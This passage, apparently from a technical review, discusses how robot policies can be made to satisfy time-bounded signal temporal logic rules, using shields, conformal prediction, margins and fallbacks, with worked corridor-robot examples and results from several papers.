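With γ set to 0.9, the clearance may shrink by at most 90% per step. If the chunk breaks this condition, the software adds the smallest correction that restores it, and the network continues from the corrected chunk. Each correction takes less than a millisecond.

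They tested this on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles, and compared it with AEGIS, which uses barrier functions to correct one action at a time.

| Method | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| π0.5 with corrected chunks | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

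The abstract reports relative improvements over AEGIS of 6.3% and 19.8%, which correspond to differences of 5.0 and 13.5 percentage points. The gain in completed tasks is more striking and suggests that the network handles corrections better when it can still adapt to them. However, 17% of episodes still included a collision, even though the software read the obstacles' positions from the simulator. The constraints cover only the gripper, so other parts of the arm can hit something, and the simplified gripper shape can underestimate the clearance needed.

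None of these tasks had a deadline, but the same optimisation could include one as a condition on the last position. Suppose the corridor robot can choose any speed up to 1 and is at position 35 at step 20, with a chunk that moves it away at 0.5 per step. The chunk would end at 40, but the robot must end at 30 or less to meet the deadline. The smallest correction spreads the 10-cell difference evenly by subtracting 1 from each action, so the robot turns round immediately and returns at half speed.

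*ActSafeGuard* (2026) also builds hard constraints into flow matching and reports a 100% step safety rate. Its constraints apply to individual steps, so this figure does not show whether a robot would meet a later deadline.

### Giving the policy the formula

Another approach is to train the policy with the rule as an input. *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024) presents PASTEL, a transformer that takes an STL formula as text and predicts one state and action after another until the formula's horizon. Each prediction takes all the earlier ones as input, so the model has access to the past and the elapsed time. The paper describes PASTEL as the first model to combine STL with this kind of transformer.

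PASTEL was trained on 20,000 trajectories that a solver computed from mixed-integer programs. The three test rules had explicit time windows. One required the robot to reach a region within 15 steps, stay there for 10 and avoid an obstacle for 30. In tests of 100 trajectories per rule, PASTEL satisfied the rules 26%, 75% and 71% of the time, compared with 14%, 41% and 46% for the same type of model without the formula. The "74.3% higher" satisfaction in the abstract is the average relative gain; the average absolute gain is about 24 percentage points. Satisfaction fell when the formula named different regions from those in training, and the model performed poorly over long horizons.

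*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to π0.5. An encoder represents the formula as a graph of its operators, time windows and thresholds. The policy first imitates runs that satisfy the formula. It then trains on pairs of similar runs and learns to favour the one that satisfies the formula over the one that violates it.

The tests used a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to several places in a warehouse in a given order. The formulas set limits on its position over explicit time windows.

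| Test formulas | Rule satisfied, base policy | Rule satisfied, imitation only | Rule satisfied, Logic-VLA | Task success, base policy | Task success, Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% | 61.7% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| New thresholds and windows | 50.0% | 59.5% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 64.5% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

The base policy never received the formula, so its scores measure how often ordinary flights happened to satisfy it. Logic-VLA satisfies the formulas much more often, with little loss of task success. Training directly for higher robustness also raised satisfaction, to 78.8% on the training formulas in its stronger version, but task success fell to 45.0%. These results combine many kinds of formula, so we can't tell how well the policy meets deadlines.

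Replanning could be a problem for time-bounded requirements. The quadcopter flies 40 actions, or four seconds, before the policy plans again from the current observation, the task and the formula. Wang and colleagues list no clock or record of progress among these inputs. A corridor robot at cell 20 has a slack of 40 at step 0 and none at step 40, but such a policy would receive the same inputs both times unless the camera images differed. Replacing F[0,60] *charger* with F[0,20] *charger* at step 40 would give the policy the remaining time. The policy would probably need training on formulas shortened this way, because its training data pair every part of a run with the original formula.

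### Splitting the rule into stages

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) carries unfinished rules forward, but it uses a conventional planner instead of a policy that generates chunks. A language model translates the instruction into an STL formula, which the software splits into stages such as opening a drawer and picking up a bowl. Each stage has its own time window and keeps the rules that apply throughout. Once the robot completes a stage, the software drops that stage and starts the next.

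Within a stage, a path planner finds a route, and an MPC controller follows it while trying to increase robustness. The controller plans only 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds, ahead, and Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines beyond that have little influence on it. The robot can wait when it is early but is less able to catch up when it is late.

STeP was tested on 49 combinations of a simulated task and a constraint, and a run counted as a *safe success* if the robot completed the task and kept every constraint. STeP's safe success rate was 80%, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, and 20% for a version of STeP in which the language model wrote a cost function instead of a formula. On tasks with temporal constraints, such as waiting times and deadlines for stages, STeP succeeded on 8 of 11 (73%), and both alternatives scored zero. The comparison with SmolVLA favors STeP, which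 read the objects' positions from the simulator. The cost-function version is a better comparison because it differs mainly in how it represents the rule.

On a real UR3e robot arm, STeP had a higher rate of safe success than this version, by up to 45 percentage points, in all four task categories: keeping out of areas, sorting objects, sharing a workspace and handling fragile items. None of these categories centres on a deadline, so the evidence for timed rules comes almost entirely from the 11 simulated tasks.

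### When no plan satisfies the rule

A sampler may produce only chunks that break the rule, either because chunks that satisfy it are rare or because none exist. The methods differ in what the robot does when this happens.

| Method | Explicit time windows tested | Effect on the rule | If no plan satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues | yes | guaranteed if the model is exact and the solver finds a plan | the solver finds no solution; the designer can allow a small violation |
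| Zoellner and colleagues | no | satisfied more often | the robot carries out the guided chunk anyway |
| English and colleagues | no | satisfied more often | the paper gives no fallback |
| Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor | yes, up to 30 steps | satisfied more often | the model outputs a violating trajectory |
| Wang and colleagues | yes | satisfied more often | the robot carries out the chunk without a check |
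| Torshizi and colleagues | yes | satisfied more often | the language model replans after a missed window or a safety violation |

A robot that replans after missing a time window can still complete the task, but it will be late. In one of Torshizi and colleagues' tests, a bottle blocked a drawer that the robot had to close. The robot kept trying until the time window ran out, and the language model received a record of the attempt only after that. With up to three such records, the robot closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 when the language model received none.

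A backup policy would give any chunk sampler a proper fallback, though none of the 2026 methods in the table uses one. The software would simulate the backup policy from the end of the chunk, as it does after a single action, and shorten the chunk if the combined trajectory broke the rule. If the corridor robot is at cell 35 at step 15 and the chunk contains ten moves away from the charger, the robot can safely make the first five before it replans.

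When the robot is at cell 40 at step 20, the only acceptable chunk is ten moves towards the charger. The corridor policy would sample it about once in 10¹⁰ attempts, so in practice the backup policy would take over. With an exact motion model, the robot would then always dock on time. A real robot that carries out ten actions without a new observation can drift from the predicted path, and the software can't correct the error until the chunk ends.

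## What happens to the guarantee when the prediction is wrong?

A proof that the robot will dock on time covers only the motion that the model predicts, and the real robot can move differently because its wheels slip. A prediction over a few steps stays accurate, but if the robot becomes unable to meet the deadline 40 steps before the violation shows, the prediction is too short to reveal it. Predicting the whole window reveals the problem early enough, but the errors build up over 60 steps.

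### How far a long prediction drifts

Take a robot that drives 0.2 metres per step and tries to go straight. At each step its heading changes by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, independent of all earlier errors. (Kapoor and colleagues used errors of about this size in their noise test.)

A heading error on the first step tilts all the moves that follow, while an error on the last step tilts only one. If εⱼ is the error at step j in radians, the robot's sideways displacement after n steps is approximately

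0.2 · (n·ε₁ + (n − 1)·ε₂ + … + 1·εₙ).

The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of this displacement is

0.2 · 0.01745 · √(1² + 2² + … + n²),

where 0.01745 is 1 degree in radians. For n = 60 the squares sum to 73,810, and the result is 0.95 metres. An independent position error of 0.01 metres per step shifts the robot without tilting its later moves. It grows only with √n and reaches 0.08 metres.

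| Steps predicted | Sideways error from heading noise | Error from position noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 m | 0.01 m |
| 10 | 0.07 m | 0.03 m |
| 30 | 0.34 m | 0.05 m |
| 60 | 0.95 m | 0.08 m |
| 180 | 4.9 m | 0.13 m |

Suppose the predicted path runs through the middle of a doorway with 0.4 metres of clearance on each side. A robot that never corrected its heading would miss the opening in 24% of runs if the door were 30 steps away, and in 67% if it were 60 steps away.

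Constant errors are worse than random ones because they never cancel out. A robot that turns 0.1 degrees too far left at every step ends up 0.64 metres off course after 60 steps, even though each error is a tenth the size of the random one above.

Heading noise affects the robot's timing much less than its position. Over these 60 steps, it shortens the 12-metre drive by about 6 centimetres on average, less than a third of a step. In open space, slipping wheels and detours are therefore more likely than heading noise to make the robot miss a deadline.

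### What a new measurement repairs

If the robot measures its position and heading again at every step, each prediction starts from the true state. The backup policy can steer the robot back onto its path, and the prediction only has to cover the steps that remain. At step 50 of 60, error can build up over only 10 steps instead of 60.

A new measurement doesn't restore lost slack. Suppose the corridor robot is at cell 40 at step 20 and turns back towards the charger with no slack left, but its wheels slip on the first move. At step 21 the sensors correctly report that it is still at cell 40, which is 40 moves from the charger, and only 39 steps remain. The shield therefore has to reserve some slack from the start, as Aksaray and colleagues' method does for moves that may fail.

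### Reliability per step and over the whole window

If a prediction is right 99% of the time at each step and errors are independent, the chance of getting through 60 steps without an error is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 94%. A robot that should get through all 60 steps without an error 99% of the time needs about 99.98% accuracy per step.

Real failures are rarely independent. If they all occur in the same few runs, a 99% success rate per step can also mean that 99% of runs have no failures. But if no run has more than one failure, only 40% of runs have none. The per-step rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot will meet a deadline.

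### Adding a margin

The simplest remedy is to tighten the rule. If the robot is never more than e metres from its predicted position, and the predicted path stays e metres farther from an obstacle than the rule requires, then the actual path obeys the rule. For a whole STL formula whose predicates compare distances, a predicted robustness above e ensures that the actual path satisfies the formula.

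The margin e is harder to choose for long predictions. In the heading example, 90% of the sideways errors after 60 steps are below 1.56 metres. If e is set to 1.56 metres and the charging area has a radius of 1 metre, no predicted path can pass the check. It would reject every action, even though a robot that corrects its heading would reach the charger easily. The margin should therefore be based on how far the robot strays when the backup policy is correcting its path, which is much less than it drifts without corrections.

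Robust control builds the error bound into the controller. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the standard form for a barrier function h:

(rate of change of h that the model predicts) + γh ≥ ‖∇h‖ · r,

where r is the largest possible model error and ‖∇h‖ measures how strongly h depends on the state. For the bedroom barrier h = 49.5 − x, with γ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the speed limit at position 47.5 falls from 1 cell per step to 0.8.

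A worst-case bound can be very conservative. A floor that pushes the robot by up to 0.2 cells per step can move it 8 cells over 40 steps. If the pushes were independent and equally likely to take any value from −0.2 to 0.2, their total would have a standard deviation of only 0.73 cells. But if the floor slopes, every push has the same direction, so the full 8 cells are the right allowance.

The worst-case barriers for moving targets and the shields with limits on slip probabilities also rely on numbers the designer supplies. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that estimates of r from data are often too small.

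### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns recorded errors into a bound, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, applied it to STL. They set aside K recorded runs that the predictor did not train on, and compute a score for each:

R = ρ(predicted trajectory) − ρ(actual trajectory).

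A positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic. They sort the scores and choose C as the p-th smallest, where

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

δ is the failure probability they accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. It is therefore at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. The monitor accepts a run if its predicted robustness is greater than C.

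The guarantee covers all runs, so the failure rate among runs that pass the test can be higher than δ. With δ = 0.1, at most 10% of all runs pass the test and then break the rule. If only 20% of runs pass, up to half of those could break it.

The probability also averages over possible sets of calibration runs, so a bound computed from one small set can hold much less often than 1 − δ. With 19 runs and δ = 0.1, the target is 90%, but up to one set in twelve gives a bound that holds less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the bound almost always holds at least 87% of the time.

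A score based on robustness works badly for the charger rule because every predicted trajectory that docks in time has robustness 0.5. If C is 0.5 or more, no prediction can pass, even with 40 steps of slack.

A score in steps avoids this. Let R be the step at which the backup policy actually docked, minus the step that the simulation predicted. Suppose 19 recorded trips to the charger give these scores:

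0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 9.

If δ = 0.1, then p = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so C = 6. The shield then accepts an action only if the simulated backup policy docks by step 54.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds the position error at each of the next H steps and then computes the worst robustness within those bounds. It can show which part of a rule is at risk. The method limits each bound's failure probability to δ/H so that all H bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. For 60 steps and δ = 0.1, this requires at least 599 calibration runs, compared with 9 for the direct method.

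Both methods were tested on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps (two seconds). A recurrent neural network predicted the altitude. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the direct method's bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and neither method accepted a run that broke the altitude requirement. The indirect method was more conservative, and its error regions grew with the number of steps predicted.

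### When the shield changes the data

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the new run with any of the calibration runs would not change their joint probability. Independent runs of the same robot, under the same policy and in the same conditions, meet this requirement. In the F-16 test, the software monitored the aircraft without intervening. A shield that acts on the bound changes the policy, so the next run may come from a different distribution than the calibration runs.

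Suppose the corridor has a smooth floor from cell 20 upwards and thick carpet in the cells below 20. An engineer records runs of the learned policy without a shield. The robot mostly drives away from the charger, so the recordings include almost no driving on carpet, and C is close to zero. The shield then sends the robot back across 20 cells of carpet with almost no slack.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an extreme case. The state x must stay at zero or above. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model gets the direction wrong. All the calibration runs use the same negative input, which in reality raises x, so every run is safe. The filter takes its margin r from the model errors in these runs. Near x = 0, it requires an input of at least r, meant to move x away from the boundary, but in reality this input pushes x below zero.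 The model error there is at least twice the margin.

One response is to allow for a known amount of change. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume a limit ε on the statistical distance between the calibration runs and the deployed system. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For this distance, their formula comes down to using the quantile at

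(1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε).

For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, with many runs, this is roughly the 95th percentile of the scores instead of the 90th. If ε reaches 0.1, no finite bound exists, no matter how many runs are available.

A shield that enforces a deadline can easily exceed this limit. The corridor robot almost never docks by step 60 without a shield but almost always does with one, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is close to 1.

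In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead give each calibration run a weight that depends on how likely that run is in deployment. Their method learns STL rules from data. For the corridor shield, weighting would not help if none of the recorded runs had crossed the carpet.

For a deadline, calibration works better on trips that the backup policy makes by itself, starting from the places where the shield will hand over control. Those places depend on the margin, so the engineer has to check them again after changing the margin. If the learned policy can regain control on the way back, the recorded trips must include those switches.

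*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* shows how far practice can depart from these conditions. Beirami and Islam (2026) used a shield to correct the throttle of a simulated F-16. In the hardest test, the airspeed had to stay within 2% of its target for the last 5 seconds of a 60-second run. They compared the shield with the learned policy alone and with a simple limit on how fast the throttle could change, running each 20 times.

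| Controller | Runs that satisfied the rule, hardest test |
|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 12 of 20 |
| With a limit on throttle changes | 15 of 20 |
| With the conformal shield | 19 of 20 |

The shield probably helped, though the four-run difference between it and the simple limit could be chance. The paper calls this "a strong probabilistic safety guarantee", but the method does not support that claim. Beirami and Islam calibrated the predictor without the shield and under normal conditions, then tested it with the shield and under heavy disturbance. They also set δ to 0.3 for one-step predictions and looked six steps ahead. If the errors were independent, all six intervals would contain the true speed only 12% of the time.

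### People who react to the robot

A person in the corridor may step aside, stop or hurry when the robot approaches. Changing the robot's margin changes its path, which changes the person's path and therefore the prediction error that the margin has to cover.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the margin gradually. The robot starts with a safety radius r₀ that is large enough for any reaction. After a round of runs, the software computes q, the radius that would have covered the prediction errors in that round. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is

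(q + κr) / (1 + κ),

where κ, which must be below 1, limits how strongly a change in the radius can affect other people's or robots' movements. In a test with quadcopters, r₀ was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 and κ was 0.6. The second radius was therefore (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and it came down to about 1 metre after five updates.

They also simulated a car near a pedestrian who moved away from it, with a predictor that ignored this reaction. The predicted region was meant to contain the pedestrian in 90% of runs, and the gradual method met this target. Coverage fell to near zero when the software calibrated only once. It also fell to near zero in early rounds when the software recalibrated after each change without allowing for the pedestrian's next reaction.

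All the methods avoided every collision in the quadcopter test, so the test provides no evidence that the gradual method is safer. The guarantee also depends on a reliable value for κ, which is hard to establish for real people.

A wrong margin can be too wide as well as too narrow. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated vehicles that had to reach their goals within 30 seconds without colliding. The table compares calibrating once with calibrating repeatedly and retraining the predictor each time. A "miss" is a prediction whose error region did not contain the other vehicle's true position.

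| Vehicles | Calibration | Misses allowed | Misses | Runs with a collision | Reached goal safely in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | repeated | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | repeated | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the single calibration produced such large regions that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. They never collided, so every failure was a missed deadline. With three vehicles, the regions were far too small. The miss rates are per prediction, so they don't show how many whole runs had no misses.

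### Learned world models

Binny and Dixit's predictor was a neural network that used each predicted position to predict the next, so an early mistake could affect every later prediction. A world model that works from camera images has a second source of error, because it must also estimate whether an imagined state is safe.

In their 2021 work on *latent shielding*, He and colleagues trained a separate network to judge whether a state is unsafe. Their shield counts an imagined future as unsafe if the network flags any state in it. Suppose the network has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each safe state, independently of the others. The shield then rejects 14% of safe futures that last 15 steps and 45% of those that last 60. A longer horizon can therefore make a learned shield block more harmless actions, even if the predicted motion is perfect.

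He and colleagues also switched the shield on only after the model's errors had levelled off. An untrained model might label every state unsafe and prevent the robot from collecting the data it needed to improve.

The guarantee a designer can prove depends on the model's error estimate. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists several combinations of model and guarantee. Gaussian processes, which estimate their own uncertainty, can support probabilistic guarantees. Bayesian linear regression can too, but it is overconfident if the designer assumes the wrong form for the motion. Neural networks can have fixed error bounds if their outputs change only gradually with their inputs.

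With conformal prediction, the guarantee holds even if the world model is poor, as long as the runs are exchangeable. A poor model leads to a large C, which restricts what the robot can do.

### Wrong maps and labels

Suppose someone has moved the charger five cells farther away, but the map still shows it at cell 0. The software overestimates the slack by 5 at every step. Measuring the robot's position more accurately does not help, because the error is in the charger's position on the map.

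Calibration can miss this error as well. If the software judges the recorded runs by the map, it counts every arrival at cell 0 as a success. Recording whether the battery began to charge would allow the scores to include the failures.

A closed door at cell 10 is harder to allow for, because spare steps won't get the robot through it. The designer needs to estimate how often the door is closed, or put a second charger on the other side. Wrong region labels are more dangerous. If the software labels part of the bedroom as corridor, the shield lets the robot in and reports that the rule was kept.

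### After the deadline is lost

With C = 6, a robot with a slack of 4 fails the check, although it would probably arrive on time. A robot with a slack of −2 also fails, and it will certainly be late. In both cases, Yüksel and Aksaray's method hands control to the backup policy, which keeps the robot moving towards the charger. The shield from He et al. takes a random action instead, which could waste the remaining slack.

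Beirami and Islam's shield chooses the action with the highest worst-case robustness. This *least-violating* fallback works for a late robot only until the deadline. From cell 41 at step 21, the robot can still reach cell 2 by step 60. After that, all actions have the same score, so the scores don't favor driving the last two cells.

The doorway rule has a similar problem. A robot in cell 10 at step 29 can reach cell 9 at step 30 and clear the doorway at step 31. The robustness is −0.5 whether the robot leaves at step 31 or stays in cell 9 until step 40, because the minimum depends only on the worst step. A fallback for timed rules should therefore also measure how long a violation lasts.

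If the robot can no longer meet a deadline, the software can replace it with the earliest one the robot can still meet. The new deadline is the current step plus the number of moves still needed, here 21 + 41 = 62, plus a margin for slips. The shield can then enforce F[0,62] *charger* as before. The software must set this deadline only once. If it recalculated the deadline after every move, a policy that kept driving away from the charger would push it back two steps each time.

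If two rules conflict, someone has to decide which matters more. For example, the robot at cell 40 could not both meet its deadline and stay off cells 10 to 30. It can either spend 11 steps in the forbidden stretch or dock 11 steps late. The formula treats both as violations and doesn't rank them.

The best fallback also depends on the reason for the deadline. If another robot needs the charger later, docking at step 62 may be a minor nuisance. If the battery will be empty at step 60, a robot at cell 20 at step 50 can't reach the charger at all. Driving towards it until the battery ran out would leave the robot stranded in cell 10, in the middle of the doorway. Stopping at cell 12 and calling for help would be better.
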